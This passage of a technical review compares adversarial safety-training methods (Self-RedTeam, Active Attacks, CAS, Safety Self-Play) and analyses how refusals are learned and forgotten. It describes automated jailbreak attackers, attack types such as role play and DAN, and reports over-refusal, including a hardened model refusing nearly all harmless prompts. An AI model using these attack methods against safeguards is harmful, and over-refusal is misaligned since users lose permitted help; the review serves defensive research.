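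A judge labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. The defender earns reward for safe answers, for refusing harmful prompts and for answering harmless ones. The attacker gets the opposite reward. Half the seeds are harmless, and the attacker tries to make these look dangerous so that the defender refuses them. A further reward discourages the attacker from turning a harmful seed into a harmless one or the reverse.

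The attempt to reach an equilibrium between the two sides comes with a theorem. Suppose the judge scores each answer from −1 to 1, with safe answers at 0 or above and a plain refusal at exactly 0. Let $r(x, \pi)$ be the average score of defender $\pi$ on prompt $x$. At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone. The defender could always refuse everything and score 0, so its equilibrium score $v$ is at least 0. The attacker could always switch to any single prompt $x$, and since this can't help it, $r(x, \pi^*) \geq v$. Together these give

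$$r(x, \pi^*) \;\geq\; v \;\geq\; 0 \quad \text{for every prompt } x ,$$

so the defender is safe on every prompt, as far as the judge can tell.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that training is unlikely to reach an exact equilibrium. The rewards they use also differ from those in the theorem. For example, they reward the defender for refusing harmful prompts. The theorem also doesn't describe how the models change during training. An attacker could switch from role play to misspelling once role play stops working, and the defender's refusal of role-play attacks could then weaken. If the attacker later returns to role play, the defender is trained against it again when that refusal has weakened. If the attacker doesn't return, nothing in the method restores the refusal.

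Self-RedTeam's implied schedule is to train on whatever the attacker currently writes, and it stores no attacks for later use. The seeds fix the balance between harmful and harmless prompts, while the attacker's reward determines the techniques. A penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model limits how far the weights can move, but it protects old behaviour in general, not specifically the refusals learned earlier in training. MAGIC and Safety Self-Play, both from early 2026, belong to the same line of work, which by then had begun to revisit past failures.

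Training the attacker and defender together made the attacks more varied. When Liu and colleagues trained only the attacker, against a fixed defender, it used a single tactic in 86 percent of its attacks. In self-play, where both were trained, no tactic exceeded 30 percent. This matters for forgetting because an attacker that uses many tactics at once keeps more of the old ones in the training data.

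They tested five models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The figures below are success rates for the adversarial prompts in WildJailbreak, a public collection of attacks.

| Model | Before | After Self-RedTeam |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6% | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2% | 37.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with refusals removed | 99.1% | 24.0% |

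For Qwen2.5-14B, training the defender on a fixed set of attacks brought the rate down only to 50.5 percent, so training against an attacker that keeps changing seems to have helped. Self-play also supplied about 50 percent more training samples, which may explain part of the difference. On DAN, another set of jailbreaks, the two methods did equally well. X-Teaming, a system that plans attacks over several turns, still succeeded 62 to 80 percent of the time against the Qwen models trained with Self-RedTeam.

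Over-refusal stayed low for most of the models, but when Liu and colleagues applied LAT, another hardening method, to Llama-3.1-8B, its compliance with XSTest's harmless prompts fell from 92.4 to 0.4 percent. Wang and colleagues had used a Llama-3 model trained with LAT as an example of a strong defender, on which most of the known attacks failed, but those attacks would also fail on a model that refuses nearly everything.

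The main experiments compare the final defender with the original model on outside benchmarks, not on saved attacks from earlier in training. If the defender learned a refusal early and lost it later, the results would therefore show a smaller improvement rather than a loss.

### Active Attacks: training the defender to move the attacker

The methods so far use the attacker to improve the defender. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) retrains the defender, or victim, partly to push the attacker towards new kinds of attack.

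An attacker that learns by reinforcement tends to find one phrasing that works and then repeat it. Earlier work had tried to prevent this with generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which train a model to sample prompts in proportion to a score instead of settling on the best one. The target distribution is

$$p(x) \;\propto\; p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x)}{\beta}\right) .$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the probability of prompt $x$ under an ordinary language model, and this term keeps the attacks readable. The reward $r(x)$ is a safety classifier's estimate of the probability that the victim model's answer is harmful. A smaller $\beta$ makes the attacker favour high-reward prompts more strongly.

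If two equally natural prompts have rewards of 0.9 and 0.3, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the first is $e^{6}$ (about 400) times as likely as the second, so the attacker will hardly ever produce the second. If safety training then teaches the victim to refuse the first prompt, which lowers that prompt's reward to 0.05, the second becomes $e^{2.5}$ (about 12) times as likely as the first.

Active Attacks repeats this change at regular intervals. The attacker generates prompts, and every prompt whose reward passes a threshold goes into a dataset. At the end of each round, the victim is given an instruction to refuse, writes refusals for all the prompts in the dataset, and trains on them. The algorithm then resets the attacker to its original weights and empties its replay buffer, a separate store of prompts and rewards. Yun and colleagues reset the attacker so that it doesn't remain specialized in old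 attacks. Emptying the buffer should also help because its rewards describe the victim before retraining, like the outdated records that mislead a bandit.

Yun and colleagues call the result an easy-to-hard curriculum, where "hard" means hard for the attacker to find. In the image curriculum of Cai and colleagues, difficulty instead meant how strong the attack was against the classifier. A prompt from Yun and colleagues' fifth round may be no harder for the original victim to refuse than one from the first, and the attacker may simply have found it later. The evidence for the curriculum is that the variety of prompts rose from round to round and levelled off after five rounds.

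#### Why the final training starts from a pool

Yun and colleagues combine the prompts from every round in one global buffer, retrain an attacker on the combined set, draw 1,024 prompts from it, and use those for the final safety training. They do this rather than treat the victim that has been through all the rounds as the finished model.

Their reason is that the order of the attacks biases the sequentially trained victim. Since each round trains on all the prompts so far, prompts from the first round can appear in five rounds of training and prompts from the fifth in only one. On the other hand, the last updates have the most direct effect on the final weights, and there is no later round in which to detect any damage they did. Training on a single mixture avoids both problems. The intermediate victims then only need to be good enough to push the attacker towards new attacks, so some forgetting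 in them does limited harm. It might even be useful, because a victim that had lost an old refusal would lead the attacker back to that weakness.

This is close to what Wang and colleagues do when they restart from $M_0$, except that they restart in every round, while Active Attacks pools the data once at the end. This saves training time. For a victim with 1.5 billion parameters, the periodic safety training added 78 minutes to a run of about 22.5 hours. But Yun and colleagues' main results don't compare the pooled defender with the sequential one, so they don't show how much the pooling contributes.

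#### What the results measure

The four victim models tested were Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-3-4B and Mistral-7B. After the final training, they resisted an average of 99.7 percent of attacks from six methods. Models trained only on prompts from the GFlowNet method resisted 91.0 percent.

The paper's abstract describes an improvement in attack success "from 0.07% to 31.28%", a gain of more than 400 times. The two numbers come from opposite match-ups on Qwen2.5-1.5B, not from one attacker before and after a change. Prompts from Active Attacks succeeded 31.28 percent of the time against a victim trained on GFlowNet prompts, and GFlowNet prompts succeeded 0.07 percent of the time against a victim trained on Active Attacks. The ratio is large mainly because the second number is almost zero. The more informative result is that 24 to 31 percent of the prompts from Active Attacks got past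 the GFlowNet-trained version of each of the four models, though results for Qwen and Gemma varied widely between runs.

The prompts also worked for training other models. Yun and colleagues collected them with the smallest Qwen model and used them to train nine other models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Each of the nine resisted at least 97 percent of the attacks.

Some of the attacks are questionable, however. The paper lists "What is the treatment of choice for tetanus patients?" as a successful attack. The classifier labels it as specialized advice, but a model that learns to refuse this question has become worse. Yun and colleagues show that accuracy on six general benchmarks barely changed. None of these benchmarks measures refusal of harmless requests, so part of the 99.7 percent may be over-refusal.

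The final test includes attacks from an attacker trained on the prompts of all rounds, and the defender resists nearly all of them. This tests the pooled defender against a mix of old and new attacks, but it doesn't show what each victim forgot between one round and the next, where the effect of the order would appear.

### A controlled test of order

The attacker, the data and the defender all change at once between rounds of attack and defence. Ung and colleagues instead varied only the order of training tasks. They used three safety tasks and three capability tasks, each with 2,261 examples, and trained LLaMA-2 7B on every pairing in both orders. Each stage lasted 100 steps, and they averaged the results over three runs.

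They measured forgetting as the drop from the score straight after the first task, as Lopez-Paz and Ranzato do. The table gives the points of accuracy lost on the safety task when the capability task came second. The numbers in brackets are the points lost on the capability task when the safety task came second, and a negative number is a gain.

| Safety task | With ARC (school science) | With CQA (common sense) | With CQA2 (common sense, yes or no) |
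|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGenQA (spotting toxic statements) | 6.9 (0.1) | 4.0 (−0.1) | 38.1 (9.3) |
| BBQ (social bias) | 43.5 (1.0) | 46.9 (16.9) | 13.5 (7.4) |
| SaFeRDialogues (replies to criticism) | 3.2 (0.4) | 0.8 (0.0) | 4.4 (−1.0) |

The safety task lost more in all nine pairings, about 18 points on average compared with 4 for the capability task, but the losses vary too much for the average to predict any single case well. Task format probably affects the size of the loss. After training on CQA2, the model classified toxic statements with 53 percent accuracy, barely better than guessing. Both tasks have two possible answers, so the model may have confused the tasks instead of losing its knowledge of toxicity. The smallest loss was on SaFeRDialogues, where the model writes free text and a classifier scores it.

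The losses were also uneven across the groups of people that the test items concern. Ung and colleagues computed forgetting separately for each group $g$ and defined biased forgetting as the difference from the overall figure:

$$B_g = F_g - F .$$

On ToxiGenQA, which covers 13 groups, accuracy fell most for statements about Muslims, whichever capability task came second. The loss for this group was about 48 points after CQA2, 10 more than the overall loss, and about 14 points after ARC, twice the overall loss. Jewish and Native American people were also among the five worst-affected groups. On BBQ, the loss was largest for questions about age after ARC and CQA2, and for questions about sexual orientation after CQA.

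The worst of 13 noisy figures will always be above the average, so some biased forgetting would appear by chance. The same group was worst in all three sequences, which is better evidence, although the sequences share a first stage and so aren't independent. If forgetting can be twice as severe for one group, it can presumably be twice as severe for one attack type, and an average attack success rate would hide that.

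When Ung and colleagues trained the model on the safety task again in a third stage, a random 5 percent of the original examples, about 113, nearly restored its earlier accuracy. In a separate test with all the safety data available, five training steps had a similar effect. These results suggest that much of the knowledge was still in the weights and that the second task had only changed how the model used it.

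### Two ways to lose a refusal

A model can lose a refusal because later training teaches it something unrelated, such as answering science questions, or teaches it to refuse a different attack. Researchers tend to call both catastrophic forgetting, but there is much better evidence for one than for the other.

The loss under ordinary fine-tuning is well documented. Ung and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Qi and others that safety can decline even when the later data is harmless. The experiments of Pham and colleagues and those in *Robust Policy Optimization* also support this. But the experiment that controls most carefully for order did not measure refusal of harmful requests.

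Methods that train on new attacks in rounds do more to guard against the loss of earlier refusals than to measure it. Wang and colleagues restart from $M_0$ to reduce forgetting, but they report no defender that continued from $M_1$, so it is unknown how much forgetting the restart avoided. Active Attacks likewise does not report how much forgetting its pooling avoided. MART continues from the previous weights without replay, and its scores on fixed test sets kept improving for four rounds.

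The two losses may differ because ordinary fine-tuning rewards the model for answering, whereas training on a new attack teaches it another refusal. The gradient on the new attack may well point in a similar direction to the gradient on the old one, and the old refusal could even become stronger. MART's results are consistent with this. However, developers also mix in harmless prompts to prevent over-refusal, and these do teach the model to answer. Because harmless role play resembles harmful role play, training on the harmless kind might make the model stop refusing the harmful kind. Results on images are another reason for caution, since the classifiers of Cai and colleagues lost their resistance to earlier attacks even though the correct labels had never changed.

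The remedies differ too. Someone who fine-tunes a released model for customer service may need only a small sample of safety data, and may not have access to the attacks the developer trained against. A developer who trains against a series of attacks has to decide how many to keep and which to repeat.

Measuring the second kind of loss would take little compute. Wang and colleagues could run the saved Meta-Attackers $A_0$ and $A_1$ against later defenders, which would fill three empty cells in their table at 800 prompts per cell. To find out what the restarts achieve, they would also have to train one more defender from $M_1$ and run the same prompts on it.

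## November 2025: a bandit that picks the attack type

*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (Wang et al., November 2025) introduces Calibrated Adversarial Sampling (CAS), which picks an attack type at every training step based on how much earlier training on that type seems to have helped. The methods that retrain language models in rounds mostly leave this choice to the attack generator. Wang and colleagues tested CAS only on image classifiers, so the results are indirect evidence about refusals in language models.

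### Choosing tasks by learning progress

Graves, Bellemare and colleagues had already used a bandit to choose training material in *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks* (2017). They gave a network several tasks, and the bandit picked the task for each training batch. The bandit's reward was learning progress. Their simplest measure of progress, prediction gain, is the loss on a batch before the weight update minus the loss on the same batch afterwards. They divided the gain by the time needed to process the batch, because a task that yields twice the gain but takes four times as long is a poor use of training time.

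The bandit, Exp3.S, keeps a weight for each task. It makes 5 percent of its picks uniformly at random. For the rest, it picks a task with weight $w$ with probability proportional to $e^{w}$, so adding 1 to a task's weight makes it about 2.7 times as likely relative to the other tasks. After each step, the algorithm adjusts the chosen task's weight in proportion to the reward divided by the probability of picking that task. Rarely picked tasks therefore get larger adjustments, which compensates for getting fewer of them. The algorithm also shares a little weight among the tasks at every step, so a task that was useless early in training can return later.

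Prediction gain is biased, since training on a batch nearly always lowers the loss on that batch, even when the loss on other examples rises. Graves and colleagues therefore also tried measuring the change on a fresh batch from the same task (self-prediction gain) or from a task drawn at random (mean prediction gain). Mean prediction gain is the most relevant to forgetting because it directly measures how a step on one task affects the others, but it is noisier. On bAbI, a set of 20 question-answering tasks, prediction gain and self-prediction gain beat uniformly random choice, while the other loss-based measures matched it or did worse. Graves and colleagues call random choice "a surprisingly strong benchmark". They suggest that the tasks on which a network is learning fastest dominate its gradients anyway, so random choice already works somewhat like a curriculum.

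Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017) dealt with forgetting more directly in *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*. One of their algorithms fits a line through the recent scores on each task and uses the absolute value of its slope to guide what to practise. A task therefore gets more practice when its score is rising or falling quickly. When they trained networks to add decimal numbers, using the absolute value improved almost every version of their method. Choosing tasks at random was again competitive in one of the two settings.

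### Long turns on one attack type

Before designing CAS, Wang and colleagues tested the effect of training against one attack type for a long time before switching to the next. They started with a CIFAR-10 classifier already trained against slight changes to every pixel, then trained it against 11 attack types in sequence, with three passes through the data for each. After each type, they measured the change in robust accuracy against all 11.

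The 121 changes sum to −1.578, or −157.8 percentage points. The selection of them in the body of the paper sums to −0.355. If each turn started from the weights left by the previous one, as the description suggests, then the changes for each attack type add up to its total change over the sequence. In that case, the classifier's robustness to the average attack type fell by about 14 points over 33 passes of training meant to increase it.

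Two attack types account for more than the entire net loss. The changes sum to −1.189 after the turn on a wood-grain distortion, −0.991 after JPEG compression, and +0.602 across the other nine turns. The largest gain, 0.711, followed training on Gabor noise, a pattern of overlaid stripes. Wang and colleagues conclude that Gabor training produces features that help against many attacks. That may be right, but each type had only one turn, and a turn that follows a damaging one can produce a large gain just by repairing the damage. Repeating the sequence in other orders would separate the two effects.

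Some of the loss may also come from unstable training. Training on one distortion, called pixel, lowered accuracy against that same distortion, which a conflict between attack types can't explain.

Their theoretical explanation is that the weights drift too far. Suppose the classifier has trained against attack type $p$ and is about to train against type $q$. Let $\mathcal{R}_{\text{avg}}$ be the average of its losses under the two attacks. If training against $q$ moves the weights by $\Delta\theta$, the average loss changes by at most about

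$$\Delta \mathcal{R}_{\text{avg}} \lesssim -\lVert\nabla \mathcal{R}_{\text{avg}}\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert\cos\psi + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_{\max}\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^2 .$$

Here $\psi$ is the angle between the gradient of the average loss and the gradient of the loss under $q$, and $\lambda_{\max}$ measures how sharply the average loss curves in its steepest direction. The benefit in the first term grows in proportion to the distance moved, but the possible harm in the second grows with its square. The average loss is therefore sure to fall, within this approximation, only if

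$$\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert < \frac{2\,\lVert\nabla \mathcal{R}_{\text{avg}}\rVert\cos\psi}{\lambda_{\max}} .$$

When the angle is large, training against $q$ is poorly aligned with lowering the average loss, so the safe distance is short. At 90 degrees or more, there is no safe distance.

For example, the model with two weights had gradients of (1, 2) on misspelling and (1, −1) on role play. The gradient of the average loss is (1, 0.5), and its cosine with the misspelling gradient is 0.8. If $\lambda_{\max}$ is 5, the safe distance is about 0.36. A training step on misspelling with a step size of 0.1 moves the weights by 0.22, which is less than the safe distance, so the average loss falls. The loss on role play still rises, because the bound applies only to the average loss.

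The bound also assumes a small move along a single gradient, but a turn of three passes contains many steps. CAS never calculates the angle, the curvature or the distance. The bound supports switching types often, so that no single attack moves the weights far in one direction, but it doesn't determine which type to pick next.

### How CAS scores an attack type

At each step, CAS picks one attack type, attacks a batch of pictures with it, and trains the classifier on a weighted sum of two losses, with a weight of 8/9 on the loss for the attacked pictures and 1/9 on the loss for the unaltered ones. It also records the loss on the attacked pictures and uses these records to calculate a reward for every type $v$. The reward is the sum of a term for progress on $v$ and a term for the effect on other types.

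The first term is the slope of a line fitted to the logarithm of the loss over the most recent steps on $v$, with the sign reversed:

$$R_v^{\text{self}} = -\,w_v\,\frac{\sum_j (t_j-\bar t)\big(\log L_v^{(t_j)} - \overline{\log L_v}\big)}{\sum_j (t_j-\bar t)^2} .$$

The $t_j$ are the numbers of those steps, the bars mark averages, and the developer sets the importance weight $w_v$. Because of the logarithm, an attack whose loss falls from 4 to 2 counts as much as one whose loss falls from 1 to 0.5. If the losses at steps 100, 110 and 120 were 2.00, 1.80 and 1.62, and the importance weight was 1, the reward would be about 0.01.

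The second term gives $v$ credit or blame for changes in the loss on every other type $k$:

$$R_v^{\text{trade-off}} = \sum_{k\neq v} w_k\,\frac{n_{v,k}}{\sum_j n_{j,k}}\,\log\frac{L_k^{\text{prev}}}{L_k^{\text{curr}}} .$$

$L_k^{\text{prev}}$ and $L_k^{\text{curr}}$ are the losses at the last two steps on $k$, and $n_{v,k}$ is the number of times CAS picked $v$ between those steps. Suppose CAS picked blur eight times and JPEG twice between two steps on fog, and the loss on fog rose from 1.0 to 1.2. The logarithm is about −0.18, so with a weight of 1, blur's reward falls by about 0.15 and JPEG's by about 0.04.

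CAS treats forgetting differently from the method of Matiisen and colleagues. If training on other types raises the loss on fog between one fog step and the next, fog's own slope makes CAS less likely to train on fog while the classifier is forgetting it. The blame assigned to the other types has the opposite effect, since it makes CAS pick them less often. Prediction gain doesn't have this problem, because it compares the loss immediately before and after a single step, and a step on a half-forgotten task may well lower the loss a lot.

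CAS then adds the bonus from UCB and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\tilde R_v = e^{\alpha R_v} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln \sum_j N_j}{N_v}} , \qquad \pi_v = \frac{w_v \tilde R_v}{\sum_j w_j \tilde R_j} .$$

$N_v$ is the number of times CAS has picked $v$, and $\alpha$, which is 10 in the main experiments, controls how strongly the reward affects the choice. CAS draws a type at random in proportion to the scores, so every type has some chance of being picked, whereas ordinary UCB always picks the option with the highest score.

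For example, two attack types could have equal weights, where type 1 has a reward of 0.05 after 180 picks and type 2 has a reward of −0.02 after 20 picks.

| | Reward part | Bonus | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$ | 0.24 | 1.89 | 55% |
| Type 2 | $e^{-0.2} \approx 0.82$ | 0.73 | 1.55 | 45% |

Without the bonus, the probabilities would be 67 and 33 percent. The bonus shrinks as picks accumulate, and the rewards shrink once the losses stop changing. So late in a long run, the probabilities approach the importance weights, and CAS ends up picking at random with fixed probabilities.

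### Small gains on photographs, a larger one on house numbers

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned classifiers for ten passes through the data against 21 attack types. Three were mathematically bounded pixel changes, and the other 18 included fog, blur and JPEG compression. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes), each bounded attack had a weight of 6 and each of the others a weight of 1, so the two groups counted equally in the average. On SVHN, the dataset of house numbers, snow, blur and fog had the weight of 6, to imitate conditions a self-driving car might meet. A developer could instead base the weights on how often each attack occurs in practice.

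They compared CAS with SAT, which draws attack types with fixed probabilities; E-AT, which favours types the classifier is weak against; and a fixed cycle through the types. They also compared it with Tramèr and Boneh's average rule and PCGrad, which both calculate a gradient for every type at every step. PCGrad removes the parts of each gradient that conflict with another, then combines the gradients. The table shows weighted robust accuracy in percent over five runs, with the standard deviation in brackets, and the average running time in seconds.

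| Rule | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 33.51 | 16.61 | 40.20 | – |
| Fixed cycle | 51.23 (0.15) | 27.12 (0.30) | 53.03 (0.49) | 2,375 |
| SAT | 51.41 (0.40) | 27.53 (0.46) | 55.91 (0.73) | 2,387 |
| E-AT | 51.50 (0.33) | 27.62 (0.48) | 56.32 (0.71) | 2,391 |
| Average of all types | 51.46 (0.23) | 27.43 (0.32) | 56.33 (0.41) | 47,241 |
| PCGrad | 52.07 (0.15) | 28.14 (0.16) | 57.58 (0.36) | 47,824 |
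| CAS | 51.79 (0.35) | 27.99 (0.37) | 57.76 (0.67) | 2,408 |

CAS comes close to PCGrad in a twentieth of the time, and its record-keeping adds only about 1 percent to the running time of SAT. But its lead over SAT on CIFAR-10 is 0.38 points, about the size of the standard deviation between runs. With five runs each, the standard error of that difference is about 0.24 points, so the lead could plausibly be due to chance, as could the 0.46-point lead on CIFAR-100. The lead on SVHN is 1.85 points, more than four standard errors, and is unlikely to be due to chance.

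CAS also had the highest accuracy on unaltered pictures in all three datasets, so it didn't gain robustness by giving up ordinary accuracy. On MultiRobustBench, a public benchmark for defences against several attacks, CAS scored higher than the rival method on one of four network designs and slightly to moderately lower on the other three. In two of those three cases, it used about a fifth of the rival's computation or less.

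### How much comes from the bandit

Most of the improvement comes from frequent switching. On CIFAR-10, CAS raised robust accuracy by 18.3 points over the pretrained classifier, and SAT, which learns nothing about the attacks, raised it by 17.9. On SVHN, the gains were 17.6 and 15.7 points. The long turns in the preliminary test lowered robustness overall. That test used fewer attack types and more passes through the data, so the comparison isn't controlled, but the difference is much larger than the gap between CAS and SAT.

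To find out which parts of CAS matter, Wang and colleagues removed them one at a time.

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CAS | 51.79 | 27.99 | 57.76 |
| Without the UCB bonus | 51.65 | 27.76 | 57.59 |
| Without the trade-off term | 51.42 | 27.54 | 55.77 |
| SAT | 51.41 | 27.53 | 55.91 |

Without the trade-off term, CAS is a bandit that rewards progress on the chosen type and explores with UCB, and it scores about the same as SAT on every dataset. This agrees with Graves and colleagues' finding that random choice performs well. The UCB bonus makes almost no difference, perhaps because CAS already picks at random and so keeps exploring without it.

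If $\alpha$ were 1 instead of 10 in the two-type example, the reward parts of the scores would be 1.05 and 0.98, so the choice would depend almost entirely on the bonus. Yet CAS with $\alpha$ at 1 still reached 57.45 percent on SVHN, close to its full score. Either the actual rewards are much larger than in the example, which is possible because the trade-off term adds up effects on 20 types, or some of the gain doesn't depend on the reward being accurate.

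The SVHN gain came mostly from the attacks with lower weights. CAS scored 51.7 percent against those 18 attacks and SAT scored 48.2, while against the three heavily weighted attacks they scored 63.8 and 63.6. On CIFAR-10, CAS scored 0.9 points lower than SAT on the bounded attacks and 1.7 points higher on the rest. So CAS may have helped mainly by giving more training to attacks with low weights. The trade-off term could have this effect, because it gives a type with a weight of 1 six times as much credit for helping a type with a weight of 6 as for helping another type with a weight of 1.

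A developer could make that change by hand. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues varied the weight of the bounded attacks within CAS. With a weight of 3 instead of the default 6, accuracy was about 52.5 percent on both groups of attacks. When the groups count equally, as in the main experiment, average accuracy is about 0.75 points higher than with the default, or twice the lead of CAS over SAT. Choosing the mixture well may therefore matter more than adjusting it during training.

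The paper doesn't compare CAS with a fixed random rule that uses each attack type as often as CAS did on average over a whole run. If such a rule matched CAS, the bandit would have been useful for finding a good mixture, but changing the mixture during training would have had no benefit. The paper's convergence proof can't show whether changing the mixture helps, since it applies to any random rule whose average probabilities settle down. It also assumes a bowl-shaped loss and a shrinking step size, and the experiments have neither.

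### Whether counting picks finds the cause

CAS does no better than random choice without the trade-off term, so it matters whether this term attributes damage to the right attacks. In the fog example, the term assigns four-fifths of the damage to blur because CAS picked blur in eight of the ten steps. It would assign blur the same share even if the two JPEG steps had done all the damage.

Over many such intervals, these errors partly cancel out. Suppose $n$ steps separate two steps on fog, CAS picks type $v$ at each of them with probability $p_v$, and every step on $v$ lowers the log loss on fog by a fixed amount $e_v$, which is negative if the step does harm. The average credit that $v$ receives, before the weight for fog, is then

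$$p_v\big[\,e_v + (n-1)\,\bar e\,\big], \qquad \bar e = \sum_j p_j e_j .$$

The rule ought to measure $e_v$. The other term is the average effect of all the types, and $v$ gets a share of it whether or not $v$ contributed. If the interval has 20 steps, the 20 other types are equally likely, and only JPEG harms fog, then each of the 19 harmless types receives about half as much blame as JPEG, and together they receive about 90 percent of the blame.

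JPEG still gets the most blame in this case, so CAS would rank the types correctly on average. But the formula multiplies everything by $p_v$, so a harmless type that CAS picks three times as often as JPEG would get more blame than JPEG. Differences of that size are normal in the experiments, where the weights alone can make one type six times as likely as another.

The measurements are also noisy. CAS compares only two losses for each type, each from a single batch with different pictures, and it uses only the latest interval. If it records the loss before updating the weights, as is usual, the change in the loss on fog also includes the effect of the first fog step. That step probably lowers the loss on fog, and CAS attributes part of the drop to the types it picks afterwards.

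The mean prediction gain of Graves and colleagues avoids guessing from counts. To apply it to attacks, one would test the classifier on another randomly chosen type immediately before and after each step, so that any change would be due to that step. This requires two extra attacks per step, or three in all, compared with 21 for PCGrad. Given the results on bAbI, the measurements would probably be too noisy to guide every choice, but even one run with them would show how often CAS attributes a change to the wrong attack. For a language model, the test could use a fixed set of stored prompts, and most of the work would be generating and judging the answers.

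## Early 2026: self-play that revisits past failures

Safety Self-Play, published in January 2026, applies UCB to language model training. It picks individual past failures to replay, whereas CAS picks among attack types. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, added replay because a model trained only on fresh attacks may overlook lasting weaknesses or forget hard cases from earlier in training. MAGIC, published a month later, trains only on fresh attacks.

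### Two pools of failures

As in Self-RedTeam, one model writes an attack and then answers it as the defender. Each attack starts from a harmful goal, such as instructions for stealing someone's identity. A separate judge model scores the answer from 1 to 5, where 1 is a refusal or a safe redirection and 5 is an answer that fully serves the harmful goal. The score $s$ determines both rewards:

$$r_{\text{def}} = \frac{5-s}{4}, \qquad r_{\text{att}} = \frac{s-1}{4} .$$

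The two rewards always add up to 1. For example, an answer with a score of 4 earns the defender 0.25 and the attacker 0.75.

The algorithm stores failures in two pools. A goal goes into the attack pool if the attacker's reward is below 0.5, and an attack prompt goes into the defence pool if the defender's reward is below 0.5. Once each pool holds more than eight items, the algorithm adds some of these items to every training batch. The model writes a new attack for each replayed goal and a new answer to each replayed prompt.

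A score of 3 gives both sides exactly 0.5, so nothing enters either pool. But when Wang and colleagues test the finished defender, they count a score of 3 or more as a successful attack. The mildest failures counted in those tests therefore never enter the defence pool.

### Choosing what to replay

The algorithm replays the items with the highest value of

$$U_i = (1-\bar r_i) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i+1}} ,$$

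where $\bar r_i$ is the reward for item $i$, $n_i$ is the number of times the algorithm has replayed it, and $c$ sets the size of the bonus for rarely replayed items. The bar suggests a mean, but each replay overwrites the old reward, so $\bar r_i$ is only the latest result.

$N$ is the number of items in the pool, although the paper's pseudocode lists it as the total number of replays. Standard UCB instead uses the number of rounds so far, which keeps growing, so the bonus for a neglected option slowly rises until the algorithm tries it again. Here the pool levels off at about 80 items after about 75 training steps, and from then on an item's score stays almost the same however long it goes without being replayed.

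Suppose $c$ is 1 and the pool holds 100 items. A total failure with nine replays scores $1 + \sqrt{4.61/10} \approx 1.68$. A half-failure with no replays scores $0.5 + \sqrt{4.61} \approx 2.65$, so the algorithm replays the half-failure first.

In the experiments, a half-failure could not enter the pool, because only answers with a score of 4 or 5 did. The first term is therefore always 0.75 or 1, while the bonus varies much more. Wang and colleagues set $c$ to $\sqrt{2}$, which gives the following values for a pool of 80.

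| Replays so far | Latest answer scored 5 | Latest answer scored 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.96 | 3.71 |
| 1 | 3.09 | 2.84 |
| 2 | 2.71 | 2.46 |
| 3 | 2.48 | 2.23 |

Replay priority depends more on the number of past replays than on the severity of the failure. A severe failure doesn't overtake a milder one with fewer replays until the severe one has had three replays and the milder one two, and then only narrowly. Any new failure goes ahead of every item already replayed. If new failures arrive fast enough to fill all the replay slots, an older attack that still works never gets a second replay. With these settings, the rule mostly favours recent cases rather than the hard ones it was meant to bring back.

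### One safe answer ends the replay

If a replay earns a reward of at least 0.5, the algorithm treats the item as solved and removes it from the pool. But a language model samples its answers, so it may refuse a prompt once and comply the next time. An attack that succeeds 70 percent of the time has a 30 percent chance of being removed at its first replay and, if its success rate stays the same, a 66 percent chance of being removed within three. Yu and colleagues make the same objection to Safety Self-Play, that one lucky refusal can remove a dangerous attack from the pool.

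An answer that scores 3 is enough for removal, even if it isn't a refusal. The same answer would count as a successful attack in the final test.

Requiring three safe answers in a row would cut the chance of removing the attack that succeeds 70 percent of the time at its first review to about 3 percent. Each review would require at most two more answers, and the algorithm could stop at the first unsafe one.

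The pool contains only attacks that the defender currently fails to refuse, a more basic problem that a stricter threshold wouldn't solve. Once the defender learns to refuse an attack, the algorithm deletes the prompt that could have revealed a later loss of that refusal. The attack returns to training only if the attacker happens to write something similar again. Replay in continual learning, by contrast, usually keeps examples from tasks the model has already learned.

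Wang and colleagues track the defence pool and find that few failures from early in training remain in it by the end. They conclude that the model has solved most of them. However, they do not retest the deleted prompts, so the model may have refused some only by luck and may have later stopped refusing others.

### Results against ACE-Safety

Wang and colleagues trained four models on 5,000 harmful goals and tested them with attacks based on other goals. The table compares the attack success rates, in percent, of Safety Self-Play and ACE-Safety, a 2025 method that also trains an attacker and a defender together.

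| Attack | Qwen2.5-7B, ACE-Safety | Qwen2.5-7B, Safety Self-Play | Vicuna-7B, ACE-Safety | Vicuna-7B, Safety Self-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (optimized suffix) | 2.5 | 1.7 | 8.5 | 8.8 |
| PAIR (repeated rewriting by a model) | 3.1 | 2.4 | 9.8 | 6.7 |
| TAP (tree search over rewrites) | 2.9 | 1.4 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| DAN (collected jailbreaks) | 5.2 | 1.3 | 6.1 | 2.6 |
| DeepInception (role-play scenarios) | 4.1 | 2.1 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
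| Simple Adaptive Attack | 3.1 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 5.1 |

Safety Self-Play does better than ACE-Safety in every Qwen comparison, though by only 0.1 points on Simple Adaptive Attack. On Vicuna, it does worse on GCG and TAP by tiny margins. It also does worse on Simple Adaptive Attack, but the size of that difference is uncertain because another table in the paper gives its rate as 10.1 percent instead of 5.1, and 10.1 would be more than twice the rate for ACE-Safety. CircuitBreakers, an older method, scores 2.2 percent in that comparison.

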